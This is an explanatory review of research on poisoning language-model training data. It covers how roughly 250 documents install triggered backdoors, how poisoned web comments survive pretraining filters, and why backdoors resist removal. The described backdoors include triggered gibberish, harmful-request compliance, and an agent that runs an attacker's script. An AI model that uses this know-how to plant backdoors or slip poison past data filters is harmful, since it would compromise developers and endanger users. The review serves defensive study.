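# Why language model behaviors can be installed with few documents but are hard to remove

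## What it means to install or remove a behavior

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and almost everything it does results from the documents its developers trained it on. Experiments give very different impressions of how much a small group of those documents can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a simple behavior in models of several sizes by adding 250 documents to the training data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee deleted the documents that seemed responsible for ordinary traits of a model, such as its heavy use of bold type, and trained again without them. In most cases, the resulting model behaved much as before.

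Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a usable one. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. A behavior can enter at any of these stages, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

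For the purpose of measurement, a behavior is something a model does on a defined set of prompts, the inputs that people give it. Some behaviors, called backdoors, appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a string of characters or some other feature. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the 250-document study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gives the example of a model that leaks sensitive data whenever the prompt contains an arbitrary phrase. The backdoor in the study was simpler. The model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. A poisoned document is one that someone inserts into the training data on purpose to implant a behavior, and all the other training text is clean data. Each poisoned document in the study consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random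 word fragments. For most backdoors, the natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the behavior appears.

A disposition, or trait, appears across many kinds of prompts without a trigger. Rosser and Lee studied traits such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, leaning liberal on political questions, and presenting both sides of an argument. Dispositions are harder to measure than backdoors, which an experimenter can test by comparing responses to the same prompt with and without the trigger. Since dispositions don't allow this comparison, Rosser and Lee wrote 100 questions for each trait and had another language model score the answers against a rubric.

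### Three operations called removal

People use the word "removal" for three operations that have little in common except their intended result. One is retraining, which means deleting certain documents from the training data and running the training again, either from the start or from the stage that introduced them. Retraining shows most clearly how the model would behave without those documents, but it costs the most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026), a paper on image generators, notes that studying the absence of each set of data requires a separate training run. Retraining is therefore a good experiment for small models but rarely an option for large ones.

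Further training starts with the finished model and adds examples of better behavior, such as refusals where the model used to comply or plain answers where it used to flatter. The old documents have still had their effect, and the new examples work against it.

Unlearning, in the common, loose sense, means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or behavior, without retraining it from the start. An unlearning algorithm typically takes the model and a "forget set" of examples of what should be removed. Some algorithms reverse the usual training step on those examples, which makes the unwanted text less probable. Others scramble the model's internal activity on the topic until its answers become useless. Unlearning is not sharply distinct from further training, since both change the weights of a finished model, but it starts mostly from examples of what the model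 should not do, rather than the examples of desired behavior used in further training.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that even this last operation covers two separate problems. If D is the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure, then A(D) is the current model. Untraining S means making A(D) statistically indistinguishable from A(D − S), the model that the same procedure would have produced without those examples. Unlearning a behavior, in their stricter sense, aims for A(D − F), where F is every document in D that expresses the behavior. The algorithm has to produce this model using only S, which may be just a sample of F.

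In their example, the training set consists of shapes, and the forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still handles circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it fails on all circles and all stars. If no single document in the forget set made much difference to the model, untraining that set correctly means leaving the model unchanged.

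Rosser and Lee filtered out the suspect documents and retrained the model, which produces A(D − S) directly. The untraining therefore succeeded by definition, but the retrained model still had the trait, so filtering failed to remove the behavior.

The two problems coincide only when the forget set contains every relevant document. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Goel and colleagues tried to clean models of corrupted data. Algorithms designed for experimenters who have found all the corrupted examples failed badly when the experimenters had found only some of them. The forget set can also be hard to specify, because researchers who work on someone else's pretrained model usually do not know what was in its training data. For very general abilities (Triantafillou and colleagues mention detecting edges in images), there may be no natural forget set at all, and some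 broad dispositions of language models may well have the same problem.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, by contrast, propose reserving "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of data, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They would use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for everything else. Both papers use a model retrained without the deleted data as the reference point. Without that comparison, a test can be misleading. For example, if a test counts how often a model still answers questions about a forbidden subject, a model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score, although a model that had never seen the deleted documents might answer some of them from other sources. Refusal can also be easy to bypass. Yoon and colleagues list studies in which rephrasing the question, asking in several languages or fine-tuning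 the model a little brought the supposedly lost material back.

Researchers are unlikely to retrain a frontier model just to obtain a reference, so Yoon and colleagues let them use a stand-in, such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the data, provided the paper says so. A harder objection is that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants, because it will still have the information if the same information appears elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and say that a developer who wants the behavior gone regardless is enforcing a policy and should judge the result by that policy. That seems right, and it is the usual situation for unwanted behaviors, since developers care much more about whether the model still shows the behavior than about which documents caused it.

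### Three ways of counting documents

The installation count is the smallest number of added documents that produces a behavior. For their gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, so the count is above 100 and no higher than 250. It depends on the kind of document and the standard of success, and a better-designed document might lower it.

The deletion count is the smallest number of documents whose absence from training would have prevented a behavior. It is much harder to find, because the experimenter has to search among all possible subsets of the data. *Datamodels* (2022) studies this problem in image classifiers, which are simpler systems. It defines the "data support" of an image as the smallest part of the training set whose removal makes classifiers get that image wrong. Testing every subset is infeasible, so the method learns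 to predict the effect of removals and retrains classifiers only to test the most promising ones. For about half of 300 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. These figures are upper bounds, since the search may have missed a smaller set.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, similarly looked for small sets of training examples whose removal would flip a simple text classifier's prediction. In one case, the classifier had labeled a favorable film review as unfavorable, and removing a single superficially similar review from the training data was enough to reverse the label. The method found a set to remove for roughly 80% of the film reviews but only about 10% of the student essays in another test.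 Yang and colleagues also note that several different sets may each be enough to flip the same prediction, so a smallest set need not be the only explanation.

Both studies concern single predictions, which are about as narrow as a behavior can get. Removing a broader behavior can require deleting most of the relevant examples. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, looked for the smallest set of examples whose removal takes the data far from an unwanted category while keeping it close to everything else. In a collection of online comments, they wanted to halve the retrained classifier's recall, the share of toxic comments that it catches. They had to delete 85% of the toxic comments when their method chose which ones to delete, and all of them when they deleted at random.

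The counter-example count is the smallest number of new examples that stops a behavior when the model is later trained on them. It need not be close to the deletion count, because adding a document that opposes the behavior is a stronger intervention than removing one that supports it. *Datamodels* offers a rough parallel. For half of the test images, mislabeling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction, whereas flipping a similar share by removing training images took about 250. The wrong labels were there from the beginning of training, so this is not strictly a counter-example count, but it suggests that the two numbers can differ widely.

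None of these counts is guaranteed to exist. *Rewriting History* (2025), a study of how models pick up facts in pretraining, reports that adding documents relevant to a fact consistently promotes learning it and that removing them suppresses learning. But the model still failed to learn some facts after relevant documents were added, and it still learned others after relevant documents were removed.

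### Where adding and deleting match exactly

Installation and removal are symmetric when removal means deleting the documents that installed the behavior and retraining from scratch. Suppose that training on clean data D gives a model without the behavior, and that adding a set of poisoned documents P gives a model with it. Deleting P and retraining then gives a model without the behavior, as long as the training procedure stays the same. This needs no experiment, because retraining without P is just training on D again. The result is the same model as before if the starting weights and the order of the documents are also fixed, and otherwise a model from the same range of outcomes.

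Training on bad advice in one field can make a model give harmful answers in unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 samples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless chat documents, and 18.72% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned. After they removed all the finance samples and retrained, none were. When they did the same with 6,000 documents chosen at random, about half of them finance samples, 13.94% of the answers were still misaligned.

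Deleting the whole set always works, but deleting half of it may have little effect. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, as Souly and colleagues found in the 250-document study, then an attacker who inserts 250 has few to spare, because removing 150 leaves 100, which is too few. If the attacker inserts 500, the defender must find and delete more than 250, because any 250 that remain are enough. The number of deletions needed therefore depends on how many more documents there are than the behavior requires, and a behavior that only just took hold could in principle disappear with the loss of a single document.

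The symmetry has limited practical use because it requires knowing what P is. Most unwanted traits did not come from a batch of documents that anyone added, and there may be no separate batch to remove. Where there is one, the defender may have found only part of it, or none. Often the model is already trained and retraining it is too expensive, which leaves only further training or unlearning. The open problem is whether a small set of documents can remove a behavior under these conditions.

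The best-known installation result concerns a narrow behavior with a trigger, while the best-known failures of removal concern broad traits without one. A difference in document counts could therefore come from either the operation or the kind of behavior. In the financial-advice experiment, the misalignment was broad and had no trigger, but deletion still removed it completely because the researchers knew where it came from. Anthropic cautions that the near-constant number of documents needed for installation may not hold for more complex behaviors, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, which earlier work had found harder to implant than gibberish. The installation and removal studies also intervened at different stages of training. Souly and colleagues trained their main models from scratch, while Rosser and Lee reran only a short stretch of fine-tuning, on a model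 that may already have had the traits they were trying to filter out.

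## Installing a backdoor with 250 documents

Before October 2025, researchers usually measured a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The simplest, which made the model write gibberish after a trigger, needed only 0.001% of the tokens.

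If a backdoor's success depends on the percentage of training text that is poisoned, large models are fairly safe. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs to poison a fixed percentage has to write more for each new generation. Developers would typically train a model with 13 billion parameters on about 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. But Zhang and colleagues had trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a fixed percentage was also a fixed amount of poisoned text, and their results could not show which of the two mattered.

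### The pretraining runs

Souly and colleagues separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data by training larger models on more data. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that researchers regard as an efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They trained each version three times to allow for chance, which made 72 models in total.

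To test a model, they gave it the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so random text scores very high. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged writing. The line between failure at 100 documents and success at 250 held at every size:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Approximate rise in perplexity late in training |
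|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The largest model needed no more than 250 documents to learn the backdoor, although matching the smallest model's poisoned share of 0.0035% would have taken about 5,400. The smallest model had the highest poisoned share but learned the backdoor latest and showed it most weakly. With 500 documents, the differences between the models nearly disappeared, and all four sizes finished with a rise of between about 355 and 460.

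Anthropic's charts of the same runs also plot the effect against the number of poisoned documents a model had been trained on so far. The 7-billion and 13-billion models began to respond after about 100 to 125 documents, the 2-billion model after 100 to 200, and the 600-million model after 150 to 250. The figure of 250 is the middle of three numbers the researchers tried, not a natural constant, and the larger models may need little more than 100. The threshold could differ by a factor of two between model sizes without changing the headline result, so "near-constant" describes it better than "constant".

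In the main comparison, model size and training data grew together. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which might have offset any weakening of the backdoor by the additional clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data are evidence against this, because the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in each. But those runs cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller model sizes.

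The older results fit the new ones when the doses are measured in tokens instead of percentages. Zhang and colleagues found that one million poisoned tokens, 0.001% of 100 billion, worked, but the next lower dose they tried, 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. The poisoned documents in the new experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so going from 100 to 250 documents means going from 168,000 to 420,000 tokens, which is within that range. The match is rough because the two groups used different kinds of document and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect only after post-training.

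### Switching languages, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude behavior, because the model's output becomes incoherent. Souly and colleagues also trained Pythia 6.9B, an open model, to do something more specific: switch from English to German after a trigger. They chose a language switch because it is visible immediately. They would have preferred a backdoor that gets around safety training, but a pretrained model continues a harmful text as readily as any other, so that kind of backdoor is visible only after post-training.

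Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through pretraining. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched languages at about the same rate, whatever the share. Checkpoints from a quarter of the way through pretraining, the middle and very near the end showed no visible difference in how fast they learned the backdoor when the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) was the same. One of the poisoned models scored within a percentage point of the original on eight standard tests of ability, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

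The way the samples were grouped did matter. A training algorithm usually updates the weights once per batch of samples, in this case 1,024, rather than after every document. When poisoned samples made up a larger share of each batch that contained them (50% rather than 10%, for example), the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the behavior takes a certain number of successive updates, so a second poisoned sample in the same batch adds less than it would in a later one. When batches consisted entirely of poisoned samples, the German backdoor needed about four batches, or some 4,000 samples. This matters little for a realistic attack, because documents scattered across a huge web collection would rarely share a batch. But it suggests that the constant requirement for installing a backdoor may be partly a number of updates and not purely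 a number of documents.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data far more widely while keeping the model fixed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The training sets mixed harmless instructions with harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests contained the trigger and were answered, and the other half lacked it and were refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 samples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar-looking but wrong trigger.

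They repeated this experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and also taught that model the switch to German. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. For the harmful-request backdoor, GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama did. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

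### A formula for the trend

Souly and colleagues also used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for simple formulas that fit a set of results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the program found

success = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the total number of samples in the dataset and b is the number of poisoned ones. With no poisoned samples, the exponent 0.9^b equals 1 and the predicted success rate is 2/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned sample shrinks the exponent by a tenth. As the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100%.

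Taking logarithms twice gives the number of poisoned samples needed for a chosen success rate p:

b = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/p)] / ln(1/0.9)

To reach 80% success in a dataset of 1,000 samples, an attacker needs about 32 poisoned samples. Dividing ln(500), which is 6.21, by ln(1/0.8), which is 0.223, gives 27.9. The logarithm of 27.9 is 3.33, and dividing that by ln(1/0.9), which is 0.105, gives about 32. For a dataset of 100,000, the first logarithm rises to 10.82 and the answer is about 37. The attacker needs only about five more samples for a dataset a hundred times larger because the dataset's size enters the formula only as the logarithm of a logarithm.

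The formula describes the trend well, but its predictions are too high. The real models needed 50 to 90 samples to pass 80%, while the formula already predicts 97% for 50 samples in a dataset of 1,000. Rounding may account for some of the gap, because the published base has only one decimal place. If the fitted value had been 0.94 instead of 0.9, the two answers would be about 54 and 63.

The formulas for the other experiments support the same trend and have flaws of their own. The one for Pythia does not contain n at all. The one for Llama,

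success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

can never exceed 86%, although the Llama model described above reached 96%. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations that the program may use, can produce a different equation. It would be a mistake to extend any of these from 100,000 fine-tuning samples to the billions of documents used in pretraining.

### What changes the number

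The learning rate matters far more than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 samples, reducing the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An attacker who poisons someone else's training data can't choose this setting.

The order of the data also matters, at least in fine-tuning. In the Llama experiments, the attack worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly through the dataset. Placing them all at the end also worked if there were at least 100, but it failed when the learning rate fell toward zero over the run, as it does in many training schedules. Placing them all at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean samples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. However, 20 samples were enough to install the backdoor when placed at the beginning but not at the end. Souly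 and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the harmless fine-tuning may move the weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

Larger models may need somewhat fewer poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, by training only a small set of added weights. The backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 15 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The figure for the larger model comes from only three runs, but the result fits the slow start of the 600-million-parameter model in the pretraining runs.

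Anthropic's caution about more complex behaviors seems justified. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to take a hidden malicious action under certain conditions. Over 161 runs, they also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the training data did not, but the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model run a malicious command on a user's computer, and 250 documents in pretraining had no effect. These studies and the earlier results are good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed depends on the behavior and the training setup.

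It is also not known whether the number of documents needed stays the same in much larger models. The largest model in the pretraining runs had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems. The number showed no sign of rising with size between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but applying that trend to larger models is an extrapolation.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an archaic one. When Michael then asked the model general questions, at most 10% of its answers sounded like the 19th century. They also trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same 600 examples plus 20,000 clean ones, in which users with other names got current bird names. This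 model used the 19th-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to Michael, but rarely in answers to other names. The attack still required a minimum number of archaic examples. In a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the same mixture produced the persona in 77.3% of answers, but a training set of equal size with only 100 archaic examples produced it in 7.7%.

Percentages remain the right measure for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much corrupted text damages a model's predictions of ordinary text, with no trigger involved. They compared the perplexity of clean text under a poisoned model and under an otherwise identical clean one, and found that the relative increase Δ roughly follows

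Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore does have to write more as the training data grows. The near-constant number applies to narrow behaviors that the attacker teaches the model on purpose.

### Whether poisoned documents reach the training data

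Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data, which an outside attacker cannot do. Anthropic points out that this access, not the number of documents, was already the main obstacle for attackers. Someone who could guarantee that a single web page would be included could always make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text from public comment sections gets into pretraining data. They took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of developers' pretraining text, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own short questions and answers, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the pages through the open tools that produced the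 Dolma 3 training set.

In 71.9% of cases the inserted comment was still there after the step that turns a web page into plain text. Three rounds of filtering followed. Basic rules about length, repetition and symbols let 28.8% of the pages through, a check for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% survived all three. Multiplying the stages gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

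0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, and fewer than 7,000 of those pages would have comments. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily handle this. In their tests, however, text in online advertisements never reached the training data, because the archive stores pages before the advertisements load.

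The comparison with 250 documents is loose because the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, on pages otherwise full of normal text, while the poisoned documents in the pretraining runs averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would install a backdoor. The estimate also depends on one set of filters and on archived pages, and real websites may block automated comments in ways that aren't visible in an archived page.

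Filtering for quality seems to be a weak defense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published collections of poisoned text through several data-cleaning pipelines and found that the poisoned text survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for matching clean text. A filter that discards improbable text did catch some examples with a rare-word trigger, but the published pipelines don't include one. Rewriting is more effective against crude attacks. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of false or slanted claims kept their meaning. The backdoor in the 250-document study uses gibberish, so it is one of the easier kinds to remove before training.

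Graf and colleagues also used slanted claims to test the effect on models. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text plus a small dose of comments that favored one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then measured how often each model preferred the favored name in new comparisons. This behavior has no trigger. The paper reports doses only as percentages, so the token counts here are calculated. The 65-million-parameter model with a dose of 0.01% trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. The 709-million-parameter model with a dose of 0.001% trained on about 280,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The shares differ by a factor of ten, while the amounts and the effects are nearly equal. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that the amount of poisoned text may matter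 more than its share for some behaviors without a trigger as well.

Fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples removed much of the slant. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift from the highest dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

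## Removing an implanted backdoor by further training

When retraining from scratch is not an option, a developer can try to remove a backdoor by training the finished model further. Souly and colleagues tried this on several of their own backdoors and found that about 100 examples mostly removed one, while another partly survived more than a million. The result seems to depend largely on whether the new examples are related to the backdoor's behavior.

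### Counter-examples

The 100-example result comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, which Souly and colleagues had taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. They fine-tuned one version on 90 poisoned samples and another on 180, each out of 10,000 in total, then fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers. German output represented harmful output, so these examples represented harmful requests that the model handles safely. Between 50 and 100 of them sharply reduced the attack success rate. With 100, it was below 30% but not zero.

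The counter-examples did not include the trigger, so a developer in this position has to know what the backdoor makes the model do, but not what triggers it.

The same backdoor had needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% success, about the same as the number of counter-examples that reduced its success to 30%. But installation and removal require different success rates. An attacker may be content with 80%, while a developer can't call a backdoor removed if it still works on a quarter of triggered prompts. Getting from 30% to nearly zero may take many more counter-examples than getting down to 30% did.

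The removal was more complete in Pythia 6.9B, which had learned the German backdoor during continued pretraining. Fine-tuning on 2,000 counter-examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Pythia had never learned to follow instructions, so Souly and colleagues also tried teaching it that first, with 52,000 ordinary instruction examples. The counter-examples worked equally well afterwards. Fewer than 2,000 might have been enough, since that was the size of the dataset they prepared. Installing the backdoor had taken about 4,000 samples when those samples filled whole batches.

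Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor installed through it unusually easy to remove. The Pythia result makes this less of a concern, since that backdoor came from pretraining updates and still disappeared. But they did not post-train the models from the 250-document experiment, so these tests don't show how long that gibberish backdoor would last.

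### Clean data that has nothing to do with the backdoor

Removing a backdoor takes far more clean data than counter-examples. When Souly and colleagues placed all of Llama's poisoned samples at the start of fine-tuning, the harmless instructions that followed reduced the backdoor's effect to nearly zero, but only after about 100,000 samples, regardless of how many poisoned samples had installed it. That is roughly a thousand times the number of counter-examples that weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests used different models and backdoors.

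Further pretraining on clean text weakened backdoors even more slowly. Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on ordinary text for at least 1,700 batches, or about 1.7 million samples, and the German backdoor weakened but did not disappear. In another run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean data as the one before. The decline also depended on how the poisoned samples were arranged. Three models all started with backdoor success rates near 100%, but the rates fell at different speeds, and one fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps.

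Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. With clean pretraining, it soon stopped doing this, but the true trigger kept working. This helps an attacker, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, compared training on text with and without a backdoor's trigger in the same model. They gave models from three families up to eight backdoors at once, each with its own three-word trigger. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to upper or lower case. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on 20 more batches of web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger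 followed by the normal continuation of the text. They trained a control model on the same kind of text without any triggers.

The batch sizes Bouger and colleagues used imply that about 500 poisoned samples installed each backdoor and about 200 counter-examples removed one. Both figures are upper bounds on the number needed, because they chose training lengths that were more than sufficient. The Llama 3.1 8B control model was trained on about 20,000 clean samples, and its backdoors still worked as well as before. So removing these simple backdoors took no more examples than installing them, as long as the examples contained the trigger.

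### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Developers usually don't know a backdoor's trigger, but this may matter less than it seems, because Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor sometimes removed others. Training Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the German, uppercase or lowercase trigger also suppressed the French backdoor. But removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one nearly unchanged, and the fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of every other type. Bouger and colleagues think that removing one backdoor also removes another when the two require similar changes inside the model.

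This suggests a defense in which one installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it in the hope that the unknown one goes too. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They first compared how different triggers shift a model's internal activity. Two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, shifted it in almost the same direction in the middle and later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means identical directions). Triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a style of writing, still reached 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may arise because all of these triggers lead to the same kind of harmful answer.

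In the main experiments, the attacker installed the unknown backdoor with 200 poisoned examples. The defender then installed the dummy backdoor with 200 more and removed it with another 200 in which the model refuses despite the dummy trigger. This made the unknown backdoor much less successful in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the models remained useful for ordinary requests. The defender therefore needs about twice as many examples as the attacker, plus some ordinary refusals to keep the model from becoming compliant in general.

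To use this method, the defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do, as with the counter-examples for GPT-3.5-turbo. That is realistic for harmful requests, which developers train against anyway, but much less so for a backdoor with an unusual purpose, which nobody may think to look for.

### A backdoor that survived post-training

A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't write counter-examples for it, and must rely on ordinary post-training to remove it. To test whether this works, Hu and colleagues pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script controlled by the attacker.

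One kind of trigger tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name in a file path, which can appear in a user's own request without the attacker planting it.

The post-training data was clean and consisted of more than 140,000 examples for SFT, about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers for preference training, and 200 terminal tasks for reinforcement learning. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

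These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled responses contains the malicious command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The rates among individual responses were 48.7%, 48.3% and 50.9%. Preference training and reinforcement learning did nothing to remove the backdoor by either measure.

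The table gives the averages at the end of all post-training:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 responses | Ordinary trigger, single responses | Rare trigger, any of 32 responses | Rare trigger, single responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Larger models kept the backdoor better, perhaps because they better retain rarely seen associations through later training. But each figure averages only three training runs, and some differed widely. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs.

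SFT on clean data even made the backdoor more usable. Right after pretraining, the largest model's any-of-32 rate for the ordinary trigger averaged only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. The backdoor appeared in full once SFT had taught the model that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have underestimated the problem.

### Stated rules and demonstrated responses

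The results above come from documents that state, in ordinary prose, the rule that a certain string calls for a certain command. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrate the behavior through conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The demonstrations were far less effective, even though they look more like the situation in which the agent will later work. After all post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model's any-of-32 rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.7% for stated rules and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and zero.

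Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a pattern of response, which clean post-training easily overwrites because it consists of similar conversations with good responses. They think a stated rule teaches something more like a belief about which action a situation requires. Clean post-training teaches the agent how to use its tools but never contradicts that belief, so the agent can still draw on it when choosing a command. This possible explanation, which they did not test separately, would explain why so much clean data about terminal commands failed to remove a backdoor that consists of a terminal command.

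### How much poison persistence takes

The backdoor survived post-training only when it was installed with many documents. A poisoned share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. When they used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model after all post-training was 1.4% on the same any-of-32 measure, in a single run. The malicious command appeared in 0.07% of individual responses.

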